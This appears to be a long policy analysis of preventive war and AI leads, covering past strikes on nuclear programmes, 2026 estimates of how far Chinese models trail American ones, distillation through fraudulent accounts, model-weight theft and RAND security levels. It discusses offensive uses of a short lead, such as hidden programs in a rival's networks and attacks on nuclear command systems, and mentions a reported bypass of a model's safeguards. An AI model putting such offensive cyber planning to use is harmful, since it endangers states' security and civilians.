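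Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another state, or consider attacking it, if the two had fought before, if the other state was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were very different. In their statistical model, the coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845 (standard error 1.006). This is strong evidence that past conflict matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with plausible values from about 0.9 to 4.8. Other researchers later got the same numbers from Fuhrmann and Kreps' data and code, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't test the result on new cases.

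The study also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter states. Yet such fear seems to have mattered in some individual cases. Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. One reason India never attacked was that officials feared international condemnation. In 2007 President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor because he expected a severe reaction to an attack without warning. One possible explanation is that the data include both states that attacked and states that only seriously considered it, and fear of the consequences may stop a government from carrying out an attack even if it does little to stop it from planning one.

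Most of the attacks happened during wars that had already begun. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two in peacetime since 1941, Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Israel and Iran had exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, so the attack fits the finding about past conflict even though it went against the forecast.

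These cases offer some reassurance about A and B. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, and neither could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Levy adds that a strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. B would probably have many data centres, and would still have M's weights after losing some. Governments have occasionally considered attacking the nuclear facilities of a state that already had the bomb, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969. Fuhrmann lists only one such attack that was carried out, in which Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War and missed.

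### Measuring what leaders expect

A statistical study can avoid some of the selection bias by including pairs of states that stayed at peace. It also needs to measure expected future power rather than current power, because a leader with a closing window fears what its rival will be able to do later. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, then tested whether states were more likely to start wars against rivals they could expect to become stronger.

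The higher a state's expected future chance of winning a war, the more likely another state was to attack it. This finding is better evidence than a list of famous wars, but the absolute risk may still be low. Wars between any particular pair of states are so rare that doubling a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would still leave peace by far the most likely outcome.

Studies like this may also miss the shifts that matter most for AI. The usual measures of power, such as population, industry and army size, change gradually. Levy points out that they don't capture sudden jumps from new technology, like Iraq's nuclear programme, or from finished infrastructure, like the railway that let Russia send troops to the Far East. They would also miss a jump from theft, which would make B more powerful without immediately changing its population, factories or army.

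Researchers also disagree about which shifts are most dangerous. Levy expects more danger when the rising state will overtake the declining one completely, because the declining state then has more to fear. In *Unfair fights*, Schub argues that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining state starts out much stronger, partly because it loses less by fighting a weak opponent and can be surer of the result. The Musket Wars and Israel's strike on Iraq fit Schub's argument, while Germany in 1914 fits Levy's. Schub's argument implies that a rush by A would be most dangerous if B were a small country. China has nuclear weapons and the world's largest manufacturing sector, so an attacker would face heavy losses and an uncertain result.

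### What separates the cases

The states that attacked differed from those that held back in three main ways. The table also includes the United States in 1952–54, a case from Van Evera's tests.

| | Expected to end up weaker than its rival | Expected to have to fight later anyway | Could stay ahead without fighting | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Maori tribes | Not necessarily | Probably | No | Yes |
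| Germany, 1914 | Yes, than Russia and France together | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan, 1941 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Israel, 1956 | Yes | Yes | Partly, with French arms | Yes |
| Britain, 1906 | No | Fisher did, but the government was less sure | Yes, by building faster | No |
| United States, 1952–54 | No, about equal | Less so after Stalin died | Partly | No |
| United States, 1963–64 | No | No | Yes | No |

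There are so few cases that several other conditions would separate them about as well. For example, the two countries that held back were also rich, largely satisfied with their place in the world and at least partly democratic. The entries are also judgements, and the one for the Maori tribes is mostly a guess.

Whether a leader acts may also depend on how long it expects its loss to last. Levy attributes Britain's patience with Germany in the 1930s mainly to a belief that Germany's gains would be temporary and that Britain would catch up once it rearmed. But Britain had to fight a much stronger Germany in 1939.

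By these conditions, an American government that expected China to steal M would look more like the United States in the 1950s than like Japan. It would expect China to match it in one model, but it would probably still have more chips and a better chance of building the next model first. It would look more like Germany in 1914 if it believed that a war over Taiwan was coming anyway and that China could use M to overtake it, for example by using it in a much larger manufacturing industry. Levy adds that preventive war is more likely when two states are far stronger than all the others. A declining state then has less hope of finding allies that could restore the balance, and less reason to fear that a third power will take advantage if the war weakens it.

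## How long AI leads have lasted and how they have leaked

A government has better evidence of how far ahead it is in AI than Truman had about the Soviet bomb, because American and Chinese companies release models that anyone can test. On most tests during 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. As far as the public knows, China did this without stealing any American company's weights. A leader in late 2026 should therefore expect to lose its lead within about half a year even if its security holds.

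### Measuring the lead in months

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many standard AI tests into a single index. Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months* reports the results. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers open-weight models, meaning those whose developers publish the weights.

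| Source | What it compares | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 and the best American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and the American model it matches overall | 6 months |
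| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and the American model it matches at hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as American models four months older. On a simulated multi-step attack on a company's network, it only matched a model almost seven months older. The British testers give the second result less weight because they had fewer such simulations.

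The length of a lead also depends on how it is measured. Companies release new models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Suppose American models scored 148 in January and 153 in April, and a Chinese model scores 150 in July. The Chinese model is six months behind if we count from the January model and three months behind if we count from the April one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

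A four-month lead can also be larger than it sounds. The open-weight models in Epoch's comparison were 8 points behind on its index. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take about seven months. One explanation is that American companies advanced faster than usual in early 2026.

It is unclear whether the gap was growing or shrinking before the summer. UK AISI found that open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind at hacking through most of 2025, so they had since gained ground. But *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a longer lag than Epoch's previous estimate, which was three months in October 2025.

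All these estimates start from a model's release date, whereas A's lead over B starts when A finishes M. In the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant argued that the lead was under two months because the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored an American model from February. The objection was that Anthropic was already using its much stronger model Mythos internally in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 a couple of weeks before releasing it. Allowing for this would put the lead at about six months.

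### Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. Anthropic's most capable public model, Claude Fable 5, had returned to the market two weeks earlier, after the US government temporarily restricted its export. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials and executives had taken comfort from estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

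K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 first went on sale and 7 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did worse than both on most tests, so the lead was longer than those gaps. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, judged K3 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out in April, so by this measure K3 was about three months behind.

Its results were also uneven. The Decoder reports that K3 came first in a test where people compare web pages built by different models. It scored 1,679 to Fable's 1,631, which on the usual rating scale means people would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. But on the hardest level of a mathematics test, K3 solved 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

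K3 was weak at hacking too. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code with 20 of the flaws on average, and K3 did so with none. In the simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

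Experts disagreed about how large the American lead was after K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute gave the lowest estimate, a couple of weeks, according to a summary of his article by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, estimated three to five months in the newsletter Interconnects. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the lead was at least four months and guessed six, and he expected K3 to do less well in practice than on benchmarks. The higher estimates seem more relevant to a government worried about security, because hacking is one of the abilities where K3 was furthest behind.

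That advantage did not last long either. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to work on safety, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In September an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee described this finding in a November 2026 joint report with the House committee on China, and concluded that it was no longer safe to assume China was six months behind in hacking. The lead lasted about seven months, counting from February, when Anthropic reportedly had Mythos.

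Reports from autumn 2026 disagree about whether Chinese AI models are catching up with American ones. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the smallest on record. A percentage like this is a poor guide to how many months behind the Chinese models are, because models that all pass the easier tests can still differ a lot on harder work. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

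### What is known about stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have been confirmed since. The best-known leak happened in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. That leak shows how quickly weights can spread once many people have them, but not how long a spy would take to steal them from a company that shares them with nobody.

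American officials have publicly accused Chinese companies of copying several times in 2026, mainly through distillation. They may have focused on distillation because China has not stolen any weights, because they do not know about a theft, or because they do not want to reveal one. The House report has a classified annex, so the government may know more than it has published.

### Distillation on a large scale

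In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued a joint warning accusing six Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The House committees add that federal investigations found that major Chinese developers did this through fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies, which hide where a request comes from.

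The most detailed public numbers came from Anthropic in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, about 3.4 million of them by Moonshot. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Moonshot would have collected 17 billion tokens. That is well under 1% of the training data for a large model like K3, since developers train such models on more than 10 trillion tokens. But developers use material like these exchanges mainly in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good data can make a large difference.

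Chinese commentators see the American warnings as politically motivated. In September the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) published a translation of a CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI, which put China 3 to 12 months behind. According to the Chinese introduction, the report did not represent objective facts, and talk of security threats was a way to lobby for holding China back. The introduction responds to American alarm in general and does not address the evidence about fraudulent accounts.

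### How much of the narrow gap is due to copying

The House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Lambert thinks that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of K3. Both have reasons to favour these conclusions, since the committees are arguing for penalties on companies that distil American models, while Lambert favours open models and was impressed by Moonshot's researchers when he visited them.

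K3's uneven results are some evidence of copying. Distillation can pass on only what the teacher model outputs, and American companies train their models to refuse many requests for help with hacking. A company that relied on distillation might therefore build a model that is excellent at making web pages and poor at hacking, which The Decoder suggests may explain K3's results. Mowshowitz, who calls K3 "somewhat distilled", thinks Moonshot is closer to the American companies in the later stages of training than in the first and most expensive one. One would also expect that pattern if Moonshot copied their models' outputs.

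The same pattern may also arise because a company with few chips concentrates on skills that customers pay for, and more people want web pages than solutions to research problems in mathematics. GLM-5.3 also shows that a Chinese company can build a model that is good at hacking by deliberately training for it, although its developer, Z.ai, might have used distillation as well.

Timing counts against copying as the main explanation for K3. Moonshot could have learned almost nothing from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a week old. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total, and training a model of K3's size takes much longer than that. Any large-scale distillation must have used earlier American models, yet K3 did better than both new ones at building web pages. Lambert notes that a distilled model can sometimes outperform its teacher, so this isn't conclusive.

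Moonshot has also published some of its methods. It changed how the model handles long texts and how information passes between its layers, and it divided the model into 896 specialised parts, of which only 16 work at a time. Moonshot says these and other changes get about two and a half times as much out of a given amount of computing as its previous design, K2. An outsider who sees only a model's answers cannot copy such a design.

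Some of these ideas came from elsewhere, but openly. Lambert traces Moonshot's method for long texts to Gated Delta Networks, a technique that researchers introduced in late 2024 and that academics did much to develop. Stopping spies or fraudulent accounts would not have prevented this ordinary kind of spillover. Lambert also thinks the lower cost of catching up may be one reason Chinese companies do so well with much less money.

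The evidence suggests that distillation shortens the American lead but that China would be a close follower without it. The crackdown that Ahmed describes might show more clearly how much distillation matters. If Chinese models fall further behind once American companies block fraudulent accounts, distillation was probably important. But export controls on chips would slow Chinese companies at the same time, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

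### What weights are worth to a thief short of chips

Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that running a stolen model could cost far more than training it did. His argument is strongest if developers stop training larger models and instead let existing ones use far more computing for each answer. The thief's savings on training would then also shrink every year, because the cost of training a model of a given quality has been falling about fourfold a year.

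Suppose A's chips can run a million copies of M at once, and B, with a fifth as many chips, can run 200,000. If M needs 100 times as much computing for each task, A can run 10,000 copies and B only 2,000. Stealing M would then do very little for B's economy. The shortage of computing seems to be real, since demand for K3 forced Moonshot to stop accepting new subscribers soon after the release.

The argument is weaker for the uses that worry a military leader most. Two thousand copies of M would add very little to China's office workforce, but they would make a very large team of hackers. One attempt at the simulated network attack cost UK AISI about $85 at the prices American companies charge, using a leading model from late 2025 or early 2026. A thousand attempts would cost $85,000, and a government could easily afford them even if its own chips were ten times as expensive to use. Hacking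 is also a use of M that depends on exclusivity.

Training runs have also kept growing. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2023 with about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and that the American company xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025, roughly 24 times as many. Its estimate for Qwen3-Max, a large Chinese model from later in 2025, is 1.5 × 10²⁵. The last two figures are speculative, but if they are about right, stealing a model like Grok 4 would have spared a Chinese company a training run more than 30 times as large as the one behind Qwen3-Max. A thief short of chips would find it even harder to train such a model than to run a stolen one widely.

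Ord also discusses the possibility that developers use long, compute-intensive reasoning during training to produce better material for the model to learn from. The weights would then contain the results of that reasoning, so stealing them would again save the thief a great deal of computing.

### A theft lag that nobody has observed

No thefts have been confirmed, so nobody can calculate an average theft lag. But when leads are this short, B gains much only if it steals the model quickly. Suppose B would match M by its own efforts after eight months and needs two months to get stolen weights running. Stealing M on the first day would then save B six months, and stealing it after six months would save no time. Most of the damage from theft therefore comes from a spy who is already inside A's network when A finishes the model.

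This also means estimates based on released models cannot rule out a theft. If B stole M and used it only inside its government, B's companies would keep releasing the same models as before, and the published gap would stay at six months. If B released a surprisingly good model, theft would be only one of several possible explanations. For example, K3 arrived about half a year earlier than analysts expected, and experts who studied it closely still disagree about how much Moonshot copied.

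A's security staff may not know about a theft either, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place. Fuchs's spying, for example, was discovered only after the first Soviet nuclear test.

A leader that has found no sign of theft should therefore be only slightly reassured. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B has copied M by May, and that A's monitoring would detect half of successful thefts. If A has detected nothing, the chance that B has M is still 25%. If the monitoring would detect only one theft in five, the chance is 35%.

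Not knowing when a lead will end could raise or lower use-it-or-lose-it pressure. The leader may decide to use its lead as early as possible, but it also has less reason to choose a plan that depends on no one else having the model. If A uses M to find flaws in B's military networks, B may already have found and fixed them with its own copy of M, and would be ready for the attack.

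## How the leader's own choices change the time to theft

In the example with invented dates, B copies M four months after A finishes it. That delay depends partly on the skill of B's spies. It also depends on how many people A trusts with the weights, how many buildings hold them, who may use the model, and how early A starts to protect it. Some ways A could use its lead would also shorten the delay.

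### RAND's five security levels

AI companies and governments usually discuss these choices using a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024 after interviewing about 30 experts. Each level describes the strongest attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
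| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in most of their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of the few operations they give top priority |

A top-priority operation might have the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to succeed. A model that could change the balance of power would probably justify such an effort, so A would need SL5 to be at all confident of keeping M from B.

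In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and developing the missing protections might take about five years. A company at SL5 would have eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4. It would keep its weights on a network with no outside connections, except for the copies that serve customers.

The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the measures RAND listed for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. So even if A knew which protections it had, its advisers might disagree about how long M would be safe.

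### Where companies stand and what SL5 would cost

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3, which is not designed to stop states. It notes that Anthropic has some protections closer to SL4, including limits on how fast data can leave its network.

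Anthropic has also had embarrassing lapses. In April 2026, a group of outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the same day Anthropic opened the model to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Nobody has reported that the outsiders got the weights.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) think in *AI Security Priorities* that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and require government help, for example to catch foreign agents among the staff. Several of these researchers work for companies that sell AI security, so they have a commercial interest in urging more of it.

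The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads, hopes to move faster. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft plan that would let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to. But this may be too late for the models that most need it. On the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology.

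Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has a similar mismatch. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it is aiming to complete a major round of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

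The full financial cost is also uncertain. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government own them.

The loss of research speed may matter more to a company in a race. Thiergart thinks dividing information among staff as strictly as American intelligence agencies do would slow research unacceptably, and that government security clearances take too long. Many of the companies' engineers are foreign, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft standard also confines each group of machines that holds the most sensitive weights to a single facility, which might rule out training one model across several distant sites.

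Companies have good reasons to put off these costs. Nevo points out that a company bears only a small part of the harm from a theft, and falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate research, but says Anthropic can't commit to this regardless of what others do. The company had earlier promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, but it dropped that promise in 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. A's government could therefore lose its lead because of decisions that made sense for a private company.

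### A monthly chance of theft

Suppose B has a 5% chance of stealing M each month. The average time until the theft is 1/0.05, or 20 months, and the chance that A still has M to itself after six months is 0.95⁶, or 0.74. If A deploys M widely and this raises the monthly chance of theft to 20%, the average time falls to 5 months and the six-month chance falls to 0.26.

These percentages are invented, and a real risk would change over time. The averages also ignore B's own research, which will end A's monopoly eventually even if nobody steals M. If B would match M after n months and the monthly chance of theft is q, A is alone with M for an average of

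(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)/q

months, leaving out the time B needs to get a stolen copy running.

| | 5% a month | 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until theft | 20 months | 5 months |
| Chance of no theft in six months | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Average time alone with M if B would match it in 12 months | 9.2 months | 4.7 months |
| Average time alone with M if B would match it in 6 months | 5.3 months | 3.7 months |

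Guarding M delays its theft by an average of 15 months, but gives A only 4.5 more months alone with M if B is a year behind. If B is six months behind, which is closer to China's position in 2026, A gets 1.6 more months alone with it.

Strict security could shorten A's time alone with its next model if it slowed A's research. Suppose the model would take A a year at full speed and 15 months under strict security, while B's research continues at its usual pace. A 12-month lead then shrinks to nine months, and a six-month lead to three. Strict security still raises A's average time alone with the model from 4.7 months to 7.4 if A started with the 12-month lead, but lowers it from 3.7 months to 2.9 if A started with the six-month lead. A leader that is only slightly ahead may therefore lose more by working slowly than by risking theft.

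### People and sites

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought that limit was unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that companies could avoid much of this conflict by letting most researchers work with a model through restricted tools that don't let them copy it.

Better vetting could reduce the risk from each person with access. Gekker and colleagues want AI companies to adapt the background checks that governments use for secret work, which cover an employee's finances and foreign contacts. They acknowledge that very strict rules can slow research and drive away talented staff.

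Every additional site that holds M gives a thief another target. If each site has a 1% monthly chance of theft and the risks are independent, the combined monthly chance is about 5% for five sites and about 20% for 22. In practice the risks are correlated, because sites that run the same software share its weaknesses. One poorly secured site could also add more risk than all the others together. RAND warns that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy even if the company protects every other copy well.

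### Who uses the model, and where

Selling access to M means putting it on many more machines. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a company usually trains a model on a few closely controlled computer clusters. Once the model is on sale, copies stay for long periods on rented machines in other companies' data centres. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. Public release also makes distillation possible.

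Keeping M for internal use avoids these risks, but it doesn't make M safe. Companies use some models internally without the usual safeguards, or give them access to the systems that train other models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that such models need stronger protection than public ones, and finds that companies say little about how they would provide it.

Hosting M abroad would give A access to more electricity and customers, but it would also put copies in places where A's government can't easily vet the staff or investigate a suspected theft. A well-guarded data centre in a friendly country could still be safer than a poorly guarded one at home, so the location may matter less than the quality of the protection.

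Military use could lengthen or shorten the theft lag. It is becoming more common, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on it between 2024 and 2026. Secret government work requires vetted staff and secure buildings, so it could push a company to protect its models better. But armed forces may want M on ships and at foreign bases, where an enemy could capture a copy. They could reduce this danger by keeping M in one isolated data centre and querying it remotely, as long as their communications worked.

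### When hardening starts

A can restrict access in a day, but secure buildings and chips take years. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) contrasts this slow pace with that of AI, which advances in months. Thiergart and colleagues add that chip designers need to know long before production what protections their customers want.

A finishes M on 1 January 2030. If A needs six months to switch on SL5, it has to decide by July 2029, before M exists. If the preparations take at least five years, as Gekker and colleagues estimate, A should have begun them by January 2025.

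If A instead waits until it has finished M and switches on SL5 in July 2030, B may already have stolen M. The chance of this is 26% at a monthly risk of 5%, and 74% at a monthly risk of 20%. A can't recover stolen weights by improving its security later. Nevo therefore recommends developing the tools early and deciding later whether to use them, since having them ready does not in itself slow research.

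### How hurry exposes the model

Suppose A has a project it wants to finish before B gets M. A small team in a guarded building would need six months. A could finish in two months with many more staff, contractors and sites, but the expansion would add 15 percentage points to the monthly chance of theft.

| Monthly chance of theft if A guards M | Chance of finishing first with guarded work | Chance of finishing first by hurrying |
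|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 15% | 0.38 | 0.49 |

If A thinks M is fairly safe, it does better to work slowly, even though this takes three times as long. Hurrying becomes the better choice once A thinks B's spies are already so close that, even with M guarded, the risk of theft is above about 9% a month.

Now suppose that the guarded risk is really 5% but A believes it is 15%. A hurries because it expects an early theft, and this makes one more likely by raising the monthly risk to 20%. That leaves A less time for its other projects, so it has reason to hurry those too, and may give still more people and sites access to M. Even a well-informed leader could get caught in this cycle if its rival's spies were good enough to make the first project urgent.

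The cycle occurs only if hurried work needs many people or sites. A small team might be able to search B's military networks for flaws from one building, and it could work as fast as it liked without exposing M much further. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its most advanced models internally than from offering them to customers. A company that relies on income from wide customer use to fund its next model is in a more difficult position.

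Guarded use also delays M's benefits for everyone else. If only a few hundred people can use M, other scientists have to wait for its help in finding drugs, and other companies for its help in repairing their software. Projects like Glasswing reduce these delays but don't eliminate them.

### Withholding models in 2026

Restricting access to a model may make a rival more eager to steal it. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional advisory commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. Lohn said Mythos was changing this because it offered an advantage in hacking and China had no other way to learn what it could do, so "they have to steal it." Lohn added that companies like Anthropic were even more attractive targets because they held lists of thousands of software flaws that they had found but nobody had yet fixed.

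Releasing Mythos would have satisfied China's curiosity, but it would also have let Chinese companies copy its answers. The theft lag depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. If withholding a model doubles the attempts but cuts each one's chance of success by three-quarters, the monthly risk falls by about half. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies has the numbers to calculate this for Mythos. Lohn did not recommend a general release, but supported early access for defenders through projects like Glasswing.

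Lohn also described China's motives as mixed. Chinese companies were competing mainly to spread cheap models that were good enough for most purposes, rather than to build the most capable model. The Chinese government also has reason to fear that an American model might contain hidden instructions. Both are reasons to doubt that China would make stealing every new American model a top priority, although they apply less to a model that is unusually good at hacking.

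On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had already released. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to make sure it complied. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

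Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details, but that officials apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order does not seem to have been a reaction to a theft. Anthropic considered the example it saw minor and objected to the order.

The order still shows how quickly a government can change who uses a model. It stopped customers from misusing or distilling the two models, but it would not have removed any spy already inside Anthropic's network. By Lohn's reasoning, it may even have strengthened China's motive to steal the models, because Chinese companies could no longer study them through fraudulent accounts.

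The models were unavailable for 18 days, about a tenth of a six-month lead. A company that expects its government to do this again has another reason to sell a new model as quickly as possible.

### Whether better security would calm the leader

Once A has M, a lower risk of theft gives it more time and so less reason to hurry. Before A has M, the same protection makes winning the race more valuable, which is why some people think security encourages racing. Both effects depend on how much time security adds. If B is only six months behind, cutting the monthly risk of theft from 20% to 5% gives A an average of 1.6 more months, so both effects are probably small. If B would need many years to match M, the same cut adds up to 15 months, and both effects could be large.

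Better security also won't reassure A unless A believes it works. Suppose A spends tens of billions of dollars on SL5, and half its advisers then put the monthly risk of theft at 1% while the other half still put it at 20%. If A gives both views equal weight, it would estimate a 60% chance of keeping M to itself for six months. With weaker security that everyone agreed had a 5% monthly risk, its estimate would be 74%.

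Realistic tests could settle some of this disagreement. Nevo proposes that American intelligence agencies try to break into important AI systems every three months, using methods that private testers can't match. If the agencies repeatedly failed, A would have good reason to relax. If they succeeded, A would know what to repair, but it would have more reason to hurry until the repairs were done.

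A could also worry less about theft if it had an agreement with B. Anthropic's policy says that developers bound by the same credible safety rules would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Between states, this would require A to trust B to keep following the rules after getting M.

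## What a leader could do with a few months' lead

A leader that expects its rival to have M in six months has a reason to hurry only if it can do something valuable before then that it couldn't do later. The table gives rough judgements of six possible uses of M, and the last column lists what could go wrong if A skipped tests to save time.

| Use of M | Time to get results | What remains once B has M | Danger of skipping tests |
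|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking B's networks | Days to months | Copied secrets, but little of the access | An attack that fails or that B mistakes for something worse |
| Military force or threats | Weeks for software, years for equipment | Captured territory, but few promises made under threat | Nuclear war |
| Market share and standards | Months to years | Customers who find it hard to switch | One flaw reaches every customer |
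| Faster AI research | Months | A better model, unless B steals that too | New models inherit M's flaws |
| A settlement with B | Months to years | Terms that B still has reason to keep | Inspections that miss cheating |
| A's own defences | Days to find a flaw, months or years to remove it everywhere | Nearly everything | Repairs that break working systems |

### Hacking the rival

M could find flaws in B's networks within days, and A could exploit them without building anything. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the essay that argues for locking in an American lead, quotes a Chinese security analyst on Mythos Preview. The analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

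A keeps the secrets it copies from B's networks even after B has M, although they go out of date. A's access to the networks is harder to keep. Suppose A hides 100 programs in B's networks in January, and each month B finds 10% of those that remain. By July, 53 are left. If B's own copy of M then helps it find 40% a month, 11 are left by October. A therefore has a strong reason to use its access before July.

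An attack on B's nuclear command network would be especially hard to test. In a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that A couldn't rehearse on the real network, because B might take the rehearsal for the start of a nuclear attack. A would have to practise on a replica, which would be only as good as A's intelligence about B's systems. Building a good replica takes time, and a leader with a July deadline might settle for a poor one.

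### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government but withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries from the public. They said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

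The advantage of knowing about such a weakness may not last. A rival may steal the method or discover it independently, or the intended targets may switch to other algorithms. Two companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, which suggests that neither could have counted on a long monopoly, even without theft.

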